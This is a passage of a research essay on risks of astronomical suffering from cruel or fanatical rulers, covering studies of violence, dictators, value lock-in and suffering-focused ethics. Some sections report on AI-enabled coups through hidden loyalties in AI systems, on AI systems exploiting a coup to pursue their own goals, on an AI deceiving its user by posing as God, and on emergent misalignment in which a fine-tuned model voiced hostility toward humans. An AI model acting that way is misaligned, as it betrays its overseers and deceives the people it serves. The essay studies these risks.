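The scores vary widely. *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity* (Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues, 2013) found an average of 27.7 among 105 men who had volunteered for armed groups in the same region. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders* (Weierstall, Huth and colleagues, 2012) found an average of only 6.0 among 51 German veterans of the Second World War. It nevertheless describes this feeling as "well-known to most combatants", which is hard to reconcile with an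 average of 0.4 points per question. The veterans had answered newspaper advertisements and notices in old people's homes, and their average age was nearly 87. Men who had enjoyed atrocities might not have volunteered to discuss them, or might have died long before. Most of the veterans had also been conscripted, unlike the men in Hecker's sample.

People can enjoy war without wanting anyone to suffer. *Coda*, an article on how people experience war, quotes a young Scandinavian volunteer who estimated that at least a third of the foreign fighters he had met were there to have fun. Many of them would presumably have enjoyed the danger and comradeship just as much if their enemies had felt no pain.

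### How people come to enjoy violence

In the Congolese study, the best predictor of how much a man enjoyed violence was how many different kinds he had committed. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* (Köbach, Nandi and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern among 367 former fighters in Burundi, who had left their armed groups an average of five and a half years earlier.

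Committing violence probably gave these men a taste for it, and men who already had that taste probably committed more. Hecker and colleagues cite interviews in which former child soldiers recall that violence frightened them at first, then became normal and eventually exciting. Gnade seems to have changed in much the same way. But Hecker and colleagues also found somewhat higher scores among men who had volunteered than among men whom armed groups had forced to join, after allowing for the violence they had committed.

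Women's answers fit the idea that fighting makes violence more appealing. Meyer-Parlapanis, Weierstall and colleagues (2016), in *Appetitive Aggression in Women*, compared fighters and civilians in Burundi. Male and female civilians differed in how appealing they found violence, but male and female fighters did not, and fighters of both sexes scored well above civilians. However, unusually aggressive women may have been more likely to become fighters.

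Baumeister has suggested how people might become sadistic. When something upsets us, the body produces a pleasant reaction that brings us back to normal, like the relief after a parachute jump. With repetition, the distress fades and the pleasant reaction grows. If killing works like this, a person with no sadistic wishes could develop them. Counting the sadists in a peaceful population would then underestimate how many there would be after a few years of war or of running a camp.

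An acquired taste for violence would matter less for the far future if people usually regretted it and wanted to lose it. There is little evidence on this, and it isn't encouraging. The German veterans who had found violence more appealing reported fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even six decades later. Hecker and colleagues found such a link only after leaving out the men with the worst symptoms. If the link is real, people who enjoyed violence have fewer symptoms that might make them regret enjoying it, though having fewer symptoms doesn't mean they would defend what they did.

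### Violence that feels right

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think researchers have paid too much attention to pleasure as a motive for violence and too little to duty. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that most people who commit violence feel at the time that they ought to. For example, a father may beat his son to teach him respect, or a gang member may stab a rival because his friends would be ashamed of him if he let an insult pass. On this view, people use violence to create, protect or repair relationships they consider right. Fiske and Rai accept that some violence, such as a mugging for cash, has nothing to do with morality.

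They support this with a wide range of examples from history and anthropology, from duels to human sacrifice. But examples can't establish that *most* violence is morally motivated, because nobody has a list of all violent acts to draw a fair sample from. People also invent moral reasons after the fact; a mugger may say that his victim was rich and deserved it. A better sign of a moral motive is that someone commits violence despite hating it or being worse off for it, as when a man reluctantly kills in a blood feud because his family expects it.

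Fiske and Rai's claim conflicts with the usual view that people must stop seeing their victims as human before they can hurt them. Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) tested that view in five experiments. People who attributed fewer thoughts and feelings to the victims were more supportive of harm that served a practical purpose, such as sweatshop labour or drone strikes that kill civilians, but not of harm that people often see as deserved, such as the death penalty. In other experiments, dehumanising descriptions made participants more willing to hurt a stranger for money, but not more willing to hurt him for behaving immorally.

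This makes sense if moral violence needs a victim who can deserve it and be made sorry. Rai and colleagues conclude that morally motivated perpetrators want to harm a complete human being, who can feel the pain and understand what it's for. These experiments measured only attitudes and imagined choices, so they don't show what the participants would do with a real victim. But the results fit the finding that revenge satisfies people most when the offender knows why he is suffering.

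Someone who hurts people for a practical purpose might stop if he saw them as people like himself. A retributive person already sees his victims that way, which is partly why he wants them to suffer. He therefore passes the third test for an intrinsic preference, while a guard who thinks of prisoners as cargo fails it. Appeals to the victim's humanity would do little to stop a retributive person.

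If Fiske and Rai are even roughly right, wishes like this are much more common than sadism among perpetrators, though most are probably as limited as the ordinary wish for retribution.

### Milgram's volunteers

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Browning reports that two thirds of the volunteers in the standard version inflicted what seemed to be extreme pain. The share fell to 40% when volunteers could see the man as well as hear him, and to 30% when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

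Milgram also ran a version in which volunteers chose the strength of the shocks themselves, and all but a few chose very weak ones. This version comes closer than the famous one to testing for sadism, and it suggests that hardly any of the people who obeyed wanted the man to suffer.

Milgram thought that people who obey an authority stop feeling responsible for what they do and see themselves as tools of someone else's will. Since 2012, the social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have proposed instead that his volunteers were helping with a cause they believed in. The experimenter had a few standard phrases for volunteers who hesitated, such as telling them that the experiment required them to continue or that they had no other choice. Telling them they had no other choice is the clearest order, and in a partial replication by Jerry Burger, nobody who heard it carried on.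 Haslam, Reicher and colleagues also found in Milgram's archive that many volunteers were pleased to have contributed to science.

The volunteers wrote the comments in the archive after learning that nobody had been hurt, which weakens the comments as evidence. Some volunteers may also have guessed during the experiment that the shocks were fake. Their responses to the experimenter's phrases are stronger evidence, though the experimenter used the "no other choice" phrase last, on people who had already refused several times and were likely to refuse again.

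Milgram's account implies that people will torture for any ruler who seems to be in charge. Haslam and Reicher argue that the ruler must also convince people that the suffering does some good. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a ruler who simply enjoys making people suffer would find it hard to recruit anyone by saying so, and would do much better to claim that the victims deserve it.

### The case against Hitler, Stalin and Mao

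In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that some of the worst rulers in history wanted more than power. They use "malevolent" for people with clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark tetrad traits, and they think Hitler, Stalin and Mao qualify. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and turned on one old comrade after another. Mao, according to one biography, enjoyed watching torture. After a group of men tried to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their executions filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said Hitler "loved the film" and watched it repeatedly.

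These stories vary in strength as evidence. Stalin's part in torture is documented, but his 1939 telegram defended it as a way to expose enemies. The story about Mao comes from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, whose biography other historians have criticised for using sources selectively. Speer spent 20 years in prison for his part in Hitler's regime and afterwards told many self-serving stories about it. Even if he was right about the film, the victims had tried to blow Hitler up, so Hitler's pleasure may have come from revenge and doesn't show that he would have enjoyed a stranger's death.

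Psychiatrists in the United States have a rule against diagnosing public figures they haven't examined. The rule exists for good reason, and dead dictators are harder to assess than living politicians. Such diagnoses can also be circular. If we call Stalin a psychopath because he had millions of people killed or imprisoned, we can't then explain the killings by saying he was a psychopath.

Hindsight is also a problem, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Biographers look for signs of cruelty in men who killed millions and tend to overlook them in men who did good. Many other politicians have probably betrayed friends and loved flattery without their biographers dwelling on it.

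The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose that 40 of 200 autocrats were sadists, and that eight of the sadists committed mass murder, as did 32 of the other 160 autocrats. The rate is 20% in both groups, so sadism made no difference. Someone who studied only the mass murderers would still find eight sadists and might well blame sadism for what they did. Althaus and Baumann name some autocrats who seem to have been kinder and ruled better, such as Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew, but they chose these examples knowing how the men had ruled. A proper test would have historians rate the early lives of many rulers without knowing which ones became killers.

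Power may also have made these men cruel. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. But that evidence doesn't come from people who could have anyone arrested, and the Konstanz studies suggest that violence itself can lead people to enjoy it.

### Whether such people rise to power

Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) used experts' ratings of politicians from many countries and found that autocrats scored higher than the others on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The experts knew what these politicians had done, so hindsight could have affected their ratings. The experts didn't rate sadism, the trait most relevant to this question.

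Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) combined many studies of ordinary workplaces and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07. People with these tendencies were also slightly worse at leading.

A correlation this small could still matter among the most powerful people. Suppose that a dark trait and success at gaining power both follow a bell curve, and consider only the most powerful person in each million. With no correlation, 1% of these people would be in the top 1% of the population for the dark trait. With a correlation of 0.07, about 2.4% would be, and with a correlation of 0.3, about 19%. Nobody has measured the correlation for dictators. It is probably higher than for managers, because seizing power in a civil war requires violence that a career in management does not.

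The measurements may also miss the people who matter most. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopathy in prisons, where they find many impulsive people who got caught. Althaus and Baumann worry more about people who are just as callous but patient, charming and careful, and who would rarely see a therapist or a judge. Their concern is plausible but hard to test, because a politician with no evidence against them could have a good character or be hiding a bad one.

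### A few rulers and many followers

A ruler's character matters only if rulers make a difference, and there is good evidence that they do in autocracies. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is more or less random. Their countries' economic growth changed afterwards by more than chance would predict, especially where the leader had been an autocrat. The study measured growth rather than cruelty, but the amnesty after Stalin's death suggests that rulers affect cruelty too, since largely the same officials were still in charge.

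Followers seem to be much easier to find. If conscripts whom nobody had selected will shoot children in front of them while feeling sick about it, a ruler doesn't need a nation of sadists. Between 50 and 100 men in Browning's battalion never killed anyone, but the battalion still carried out its orders. Gnade's pleasure would have mattered little if his superiors hadn't sent him to Poland. So one ruler who wants people to suffer is probably more dangerous than thousands of followers who don't, or even a good number who do.

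A ruler needn't be a sadist to cause suffering on a vast scale. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, told its leaders in 1943 that they had seen a thousand corpses lie together and had remained decent. He seems to have regarded mass murder as an unpleasant duty. A ruler who saw eternal punishment the same way could be as dangerous as one who enjoyed inflicting it, and would find it easier to recruit people who share his sense of justice.

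Followers can still keep a ruler from getting everything he wants. Trapp's men killed when their comrades were watching and often spared people when they weren't. A ruler who only wants his enemies dead can tolerate some of this, because he can send another unit to kill the people who were spared. But a ruler who wants them to suffer for years has to rely on men like Gnade or keep watching all the others.

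## Whether such wishes could gain power, last and be carried out

One reason to think advanced AI could make a cruel ruler more dangerous than any before him is that obedient machines could carry out his orders. He wouldn't need sadistic followers, and nobody would quietly spare his victims. But to cause astronomical suffering, he would still have to gain power, keep it, and go on wanting the suffering after he'd had time to think about it. He would also need victims, and neighbours who didn't stop him.

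The earlier illustration assumed a 5% chance that people who value suffering would gain and keep control of resources. Several researchers have written about how a small group might gain and keep such control, though most worry about tyranny in general and say little about cruelty.

### Taking power without followers

A general who wants to overthrow his government needs soldiers who will follow him and officials who will keep the country running afterwards. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check. A president or chief executive could replace his staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later depend on. Or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to outwit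 everyone else.

None of this requires a cruel plotter, but an obedient AI system would carry out a sadist's orders as reliably as anyone else's. Companies could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide, but this wouldn't help much if the plotters controlled the training.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and then hand it over, because they couldn't easily use humans to control the systems at the same time. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them a very good opportunity to pursue those goals. So some would-be tyrants might lose control to AI systems that are indifferent to suffering. That could still be a catastrophe, but any suffering would be a by-product.

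Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In *New 80k problem profile*, a summary of her introduction to the subject for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that automation could reduce the value of human labour and give small groups large AI workforces. Strikes would have little effect on a ruler who didn't need workers. One AI developer might also pull far ahead of the rest.

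It's harder to say whether cruel people would be the ones to benefit. Fanatics have often taken power by force, as Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution did. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes this to their certainty, their loyalty to each other and their willingness to use terror. Fanatics also tend to put resources into weapons. North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its GDP on its military and nuclear programme, although many of its people are malnourished.

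But fanatics also quarrel with other fanatics, drive talented people abroad and make bad decisions for doctrinal reasons. The Nazis' nuclear programme failed partly because they rejected "Jewish physics", and many scientists who fled the Nazis helped Germany's enemies. ISIS, the jihadist group that seized parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, wasted resources holding an unimportant town because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle.

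The three regimes that Althaus, Harris and colleagues consider clearly fanatical, in Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, produce only about 0.5% of the world's GDP. They have almost no chance of catching up with the leading American AI companies, although they might steal from them. A cruel person who took power with AI would therefore probably start inside a leading country or company. This makes the evidence about dictators less useful, because the qualities that help someone win a civil war may not help them reach the top of an AI company. The small correlation between psychopathic tendencies and leadership in ordinary workplaces may be a better guide.

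### Keeping power indefinitely

Every tyranny so far has ended or is still young. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* names three forces that bring them down: foreign enemies, resistance at home and problems with succession. Resistance at home has a poor record against the worst regimes. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died.

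Some rulers have tried to put off death. Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for longevity research and received transfusions of young people's blood, but he died in 1994. Much can change when a ruler dies. After Stalin's death, successors who found the camps wasteful declared an amnesty. A ruler who could live indefinitely, or appoint an AI system as his successor, would never be replaced by such people.

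*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI-based institutions could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goals of human institutions change because people die and their successors want different things, but an AI system can keep an exact record of its goals and restore itself from a backup when they start to change.

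Keeping the record exact is the easy part. Suppose a ruler's instructions take up one gigabyte, or eight billion bits. He stores five copies, and once a year a machine compares them and sets each bit to the value that most copies have. If a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, the majority will be wrong only when at least three of the five copies flip the same bit in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of this for any one bit is about

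**10 × (10<sup>-6</sup>)<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>-17</sup>**

The chance of even one lasting error in eight billion bits over a million years is about 8%. With seven copies, it falls to less than one in three million.

This only works if the copies fail independently. A flaw in the checking software, or an enemy who reached all seven copies, could ruin them all. An exact record of an order also doesn't settle what the order means. For example, a command to punish traitors might be hard to apply to kinds of minds nobody had imagined when the ruler wrote it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store a mind it trusts and consult it about such questions, starting from the same saved state each time.

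They also mention the extreme measure of preventing all reasoning that might change the regime's values, including philosophy. One reader asked whether a regime could do this without giving up new technology, which often raises philosophical questions. A regime might accept that loss if it had no rivals, but otherwise it would risk falling behind them.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* takes a similar view of how long institutions could last if AI systems enforced them, and says their creation is fairly likely within our lifetimes. But the institutions could enforce good values as easily as bad ones. Buhler suspects that cruel people would be more eager to use them. He argues that humble altruists would want to leave later generations free to change course, and that people who carelessly gave an AI system some random goal wouldn't try hard to preserve it.

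Ambitious rulers have tried to make their values permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of Egyptian gods other than Aten and built monuments meant to stand forever. After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments. But well-meaning people might want permanence too. For example, someone who cares about preventing torture has a reason to make a ban on it last.

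### Two estimates that measure different things

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, originally put the chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world forever at about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a copy of the article on a discussion forum, mentions an update in response to feedback, and the current figure is about a hundred times higher. Clare reached each figure by multiplying three guesses:

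| | Original version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | 10% that an AI system gives whoever controls it a decisive edge | 25% that technology makes permanent rule possible |
| The attempt | 3% that the first state to have it is or becomes totalitarian | 25% that a leader or group tries to use it this way |
| Success | 1% that the state makes its rule permanent | 5% that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed |
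| **Product** | **0.003%** | **0.3%** |

The steps differ slightly, but nobody has data on any of them, so the hundredfold change mostly reflects different judgements. That is a good reason not to put much weight on either figure.

In response to the original version, Althaus agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or even most of the future. But he guessed there was perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a non-trivial share of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. He added that he hadn't thought much about the number.

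Controlling a share of the future is much easier than controlling all of it. Suppose the future contains 20 equally powerful states, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling permanently under a cruel regime. The chance that at least one falls is about 18%, while the chance that all of them fall is almost zero. Clare's original figure is about control of the whole future, while Althaus's guess is about control of a share of it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus give a 74% chance that several powers will remain after AI transforms the world, so Althaus's question may be more relevant.

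Dividing the world makes it more likely that some cruel regime will exist, but it doesn't necessarily increase expected suffering. In the example, cruel regimes would hold 1% of all resources on average, the same as with a single world state that had a 1% chance of falling under cruel rule. A cruel regime in a divided world would also be smaller and have neighbours who might restrain it.

The estimates also differ in what the regime has to do. Clare's regime only has to be totalitarian, so it could keep everyone obedient forever without wanting anyone to suffer. Althaus's regime has to cause astronomical suffering, which should make it less likely. His estimate is still higher because his regime has to control much less territory.

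In its current article, 80,000 Hours partly agrees with him. It thinks that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the far future, and that such a regime could buy, copy or steal the technology. However, the third step of the calculation still requires a decisive advantage over rivals, while a regime content with its own territory might only need to be strong enough to deter attack.

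The article quotes an estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan that is also about world government. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raise it to 25% if only one is left. The chance depends on the number of countries partly by definition, because a world government can't coexist with a hundred independent countries. The estimate is of little use for judging the chance that one of those hundred will be horrible forever.

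Althaus mentions one crude way to estimate a regime's share of the future, which is to assume it will equal the regime's current share of world GDP. Autocracies have perhaps 20–25%, but that includes China, where he thinks most people are probably doing fairly well. The three clearly fanatical regimes have 0.5%, so the estimate changes by a factor of at least 40 depending on which regimes one counts.

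### Whether the wish would survive reflection

Some people hope that AI systems will act on the wishes their users would have after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. This approach would remove some cruel wishes. For example, a ruler who wants to punish a minority for a plot that never happened has no reason to do so once he learns and accepts the truth.

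Althaus doubts that fanatics would accept it, because their ideologies treat doubt as evil. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were, and a fanatic may wish to be more zealous. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state who obtains a superintelligent AI system in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. If he learned the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI system that put his interests first might spare him this and try to make the world fit his beliefs instead.

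Many less extreme people also say they wouldn't follow the evidence. About 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranians and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. But these questions are abstract, and people don't always think as their official beliefs require. About 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism.

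Fanatical regimes have softened too. China's leaders replaced Mao's fanaticism with much more pragmatic policies after he died, just as Stalin's successors emptied many of his camps. This is good evidence that cruel policies can fade, but both changes came after new leaders took over. We don't know whether Mao or Stalin would have changed his mind if he'd had a thousand years to think. If future rulers don't die, we can't count on successors to moderate their regimes.

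A sadist's wish doesn't rest on a factual mistake, so learning the facts won't remove it. He might still choose to get rid of it, as a smoker might take a pill to stop wanting cigarettes, but Althaus doesn't know how many sadists would.

A retributive wish depends on the philosophical belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and arguments might weaken this belief. Shariff and colleagues (2014) found that people recommended shorter prison sentences after reading a case against free will. However, a meta-analysis by Genschow and colleagues (2023) found no convincing evidence that weakening people's belief in free will has effects like this. Reading a few pages is also very different from reflecting for years, so these experiments leave open whether arguments would weaken retributive wishes.

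The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general difficulty in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Some AI researchers fear that a powerful AI system with values slightly different from ours would create a world we'd consider worthless. Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ from one another's. If small differences grow during reflection, two people who agree about almost everything today could end up wanting very different worlds.

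This is a reason to doubt that everyone would converge on kindness. Buhler mentions the possibility that someone with mildly malevolent wishes could come out of such a process with much worse ones. But it's also a reason to doubt that a retributive person would stay retributive, so Carlsmith's argument supports uncertainty more than it supports Althaus's view.

The result of reflection may depend heavily on who takes part. If all of humanity reflected together, people who wanted others to suffer would have to defend that wish to everyone else, including the proposed victims. A ruler who reflected with only a flattering AI system might just become more sure of himself.

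### Whether believers might build a hell

Some survey respondents said that humans should create hell if it doesn't exist. Althaus, Harris and colleagues speculate about how a religious ruler might come to try. He might want to make scripture come true, which was apparently part of Yigal Amir's reason for assassinating the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. Or members of a fanatical movement might compete to show their commitment, until anyone who proposed merely executing the movement's enemies looked weak.

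Their strangest suggestion is that an AI system might build a hell even if nobody ordered it to. If its user believed in heaven and hell, a system trying to meet all his expectations might create both and pretend that God had done it. But the system could satisfy him with a convincing show of suffering that hurt no one. It would need real victims only if it cared whether his belief was true, and its willingness to pose as God suggests that it wouldn't care much.

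Christians who think it blasphemous for humans to build a hell can cite Paul's letter to the Romans, which tells them to leave vengeance to God. Muslims who think so can cite a hadith in which Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas criticises the caliph Ali for burning some people, because Muhammad had told his followers not to punish anyone with God's punishment. A believer who built a hell would also have to explain why God's hell wasn't enough.

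These objections would probably stop nearly all believers, but they didn't stop ISIS. In 2015 the group burned a captured Jordanian pilot to death and published a religious ruling to justify it, though many Muslim scholars condemned the killing as contrary to Islam. A fanatical group can therefore reinterpret a clear prohibition when it wants to. But this case doesn't show that anyone would keep a prisoner in torment forever, because ISIS killed the pilot for propaganda and revenge, and his death served both purposes.

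Secular fanatics don't have to worry about blasphemy, but they have no scripture that describes a hell, so they would have to come up with the idea themselves.

### Finding victims

To cause astronomical suffering, a ruler would need an astronomical number of victims, or victims who lived for an astronomically long time. Most of the scenarios involve digital minds, because computers might be able to run enormous numbers of them cheaply. Nobody knows whether such minds could suffer. If they couldn't, a sadist who knew this would lose interest in them, and one who wrongly believed they could might try to torment them forever without causing any suffering. Astronomical suffering would then require human or animal victims, which are much more expensive to keep and would have to live on a vast number of planets.

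Even if digital minds can suffer, most people who mistreat them may not want to hurt them. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a state denies AI systems any protection and uses them for national goals in ways that make them suffer. Their suffering would be a by-product of how the state used them rather than its purpose.

A retributive ruler would also struggle to justify punishing newly created minds, because they haven't done anything wrong. To justify punishing a digital copy of his enemy, he would have to believe that the copy shared the enemy's guilt. He might well reject that idea if he wants justice, but if he accepted it, he could create an almost unlimited number of copies to punish.

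Longer lifespans could extend ordinary punishments too. In 2013, the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed whether life-extending technology might one day allow longer sentences for terrible crimes. She was thinking about the case of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old English boy whose mother and stepfather starved him and beat him to death. Their minimum sentence of 30 years seemed too light to her. She raised the idea of longer sentences as a philosophical question and wasn't proposing a policy.

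Roache's example shows how very long punishments could appeal to people who aren't fanatics. A 30-year sentence takes up more than a third of an 80-year life. To take up the same share of a thousand-year life, it would have to last 375 years. But after two or three centuries, the prisoner might have changed so much that punishing him would seem like punishing someone else. Most countries already release some prisoners early because they have changed, and longer lives would give prisoners more time to change.

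### Whether other powers would intervene

80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for all of them. They have considerable means to do so. NATO members spent almost $1.2 trillion on defence in 2023. Althaus is less sure they would resist, because autocracies often help each other.

Countries also have much less reason to fear a regime that is cruel only within its own borders. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, but it acted after the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly attacked Vietnamese territory. Many other governments then voted to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations.

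Intervention may also become harder. North Korea's GDP is only about $30 billion, yet it deters far richer countries by threatening them with enormous damage. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that space settlement or advanced AI could favour defenders even more. Governments may also stay out because they value sovereignty, don't want to look like colonisers, or need one tyrant's help against another, as the Allies needed Stalin's against Hitler. If the victims were digital, doubts about whether they could suffer would give everyone an excuse to do nothing.

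### The decline of judicial torture

The decline of cruel official punishments is also a large and hopeful counterexample. For centuries, courts in much of Europe routinely used torture in criminal cases. Nearly all European states abolished it between 1740 and the 1830s. Governments also gradually gave up executions designed to be painful, and China abolished its slowest method in 1905. States became far richer and more powerful over this period and could have inflicted much more cruelty, but they chose to inflict less, at least in their official punishments.

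Historians disagree about why the courts stopped using torture. One popular explanation is the influence of Enlightenment writers such as Cesare Beccaria, who attacked torture as cruel and unreliable. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), John Langbein argued that a change in the rules of evidence mattered more. Under the old rules, a court usually needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to sentence someone to death, and it used torture to get the confession. Once courts could impose lesser punishments on weaker evidence, they needed fewer confessions.

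If Langbein is right, judges used torture as a means to an end, as MacAskill would expect, and stopped when they had a substitute. That's reassuring about the judges, but it doesn't show that people stopped wanting criminals to suffer. The end of painful executions is better evidence of a change in what people wanted, because those executions were punishments, not a way to get information. Even so, governments had used them partly to frighten the public, and may have given them up because police and prisons did this better.

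The change could also be reversed. Russia abolished judicial torture in 1801, but in 1937 Stalin's leadership permitted its interrogators to use torture. Amnesty International said in 2014 it had received reports of torture or other ill-treatment from 141 countries over the previous five years. Most governments now deny or hide torture, which suggests they expect people to object. A ruler with no voters, courts or foreign journalists to worry about would have no reason to hide it.

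### Cruel preferences in AI systems

Macé and colleagues worry in their notes on spite that AI systems might also come to want suffering, or to want to thwart others, without a cruel person in charge. Suppose developers train a system on a game in which its reward is its own score minus its rival's. If it can give up one point to make the rival lose five, it gains four points of reward, so training will teach it to do so. It may then keep harming others at its own expense in situations that have no score. Being known as vengeful can also help a system in bargaining, because rivals will take its threats seriously.

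Some recent experiments suggest that harmful behaviour can spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't disclose them. Afterwards, the model gave hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned something about the character of the assistant in the examples, as well as how to write flawed code.

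Researchers at OpenAI then found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and helped produce these answers. This finding weakens Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that AI systems with alien goals would mostly pursue outcomes that humans are neutral about. Today's systems learn from human writing, which contains many villains, so they can adopt a cruel character much more easily than if their goals were chosen at random.

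A model can adopt a cruel character without wanting anyone to suffer. Nobody has shown that these models would pass the four tests for an intrinsic preference, and most of the model's answers showed no hostility. The OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. That is encouraging as long as the people who control a system notice the problem and want to fix it.

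## What follows for priorities

Two people can agree on every probability in Althaus's argument and still give money to different causes. Suppose that if humanity survives, half of all resources will go to good lives and an expected 0.005% to causing suffering for its own sake, as in the earlier illustration. One person may conclude that the future will be wonderful and that preventing human extinction matters most. Another may think torture is so much worse than happiness is good that preventing torture should come first.

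### How much suffering would have to count

Assume for now that a unit of resources produces as much suffering in a sadist's hands as it produces good in anyone else's. The future would then contain 10,000 times as much good as deliberate suffering:

**50% ÷ 0.005% = 10,000**

So a unit of suffering would have to count 10,000 times as much as a unit of good to cancel it out.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus, 2018) names the two numbers in this comparison. The E-ratio is how much good someone expects for each unit of bad, here 10,000. The N-ratio is how much more important they think it is to reduce bads than to increase goods. The further someone's E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, the more they should favour preventing extinction, other things being equal. If their N-ratio is higher, they should favour preventing s-risks or improving the future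 in other ways.

To estimate people's N-ratios, Althaus suggests asking them for the smallest X at which they would create a world where X people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely. Someone who answers "a million" wants 10,000 happy people for every suffering one, which is the break-even figure. Althaus warns that the answers will depend on the wording and on the kind of suffering. He imagines a woman who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, yet would accept a week of depression for one good hour, so she has no single N-ratio.

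The break-even figure also depends heavily on how much suffering a unit of resources can produce, and on the chance that people who want suffering gain lasting control:

| Chance of lasting control | Suffering as intense as the good | 100 times as intense | 10,000 times as intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.05% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the top right corner, even a classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, would think the future no better than nothing. But the columns compare the intensity of suffering with that of happiness, and technology that let a sadist design minds for misery would presumably let other people design minds for joy. If suffering and happiness both became 100 times more intense, the figure would go back to 10,000.

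Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* gives a reason, credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, why the worst experiences might be more intense than the best ones. An animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce in a moment, but the best single event can only bring it some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a quick gain in power. Evolution would therefore have selected more strongly for extreme agony than for extreme ecstasy. This seems plausible for animals, but an engineer could design a digital mind without this asymmetry.

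Someone can also prioritise s-risks while expecting the future to be very good. Suppose one charity could raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, and another could, for the same money, cut the chance of lasting cruel rule from 5% to 4%. The first would add good worth 0.5% of all resources, while the second would prevent suffering worth 0.001%. At equal intensity, the second charity is better if suffering counts more than about 500 times as much as good, a threshold well below 10,000. If the first charity could raise the chance of survival by only a tenth of a point, perhaps because others had already taken the best opportunities, the threshold would be about 50.

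### Views that refuse to trade

On some suffering-focused views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Philosophers call this lexical priority. Someone with this view compares two futures by how much extreme suffering they contain, and considers happiness only if they are tied. The table above doesn't apply to them, because their N-ratio is infinite.

*Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023), by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, includes several defences of such views. His *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* disputes MacAskill's claim that any argument against creating a miserable life would also be a good argument for creating a flourishing one. Vinding thinks many arguments support the first conclusion and count against the second. For example, someone might argue that a miserable person exists and needs help,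 while a happy person who is never created isn't there to miss anything.

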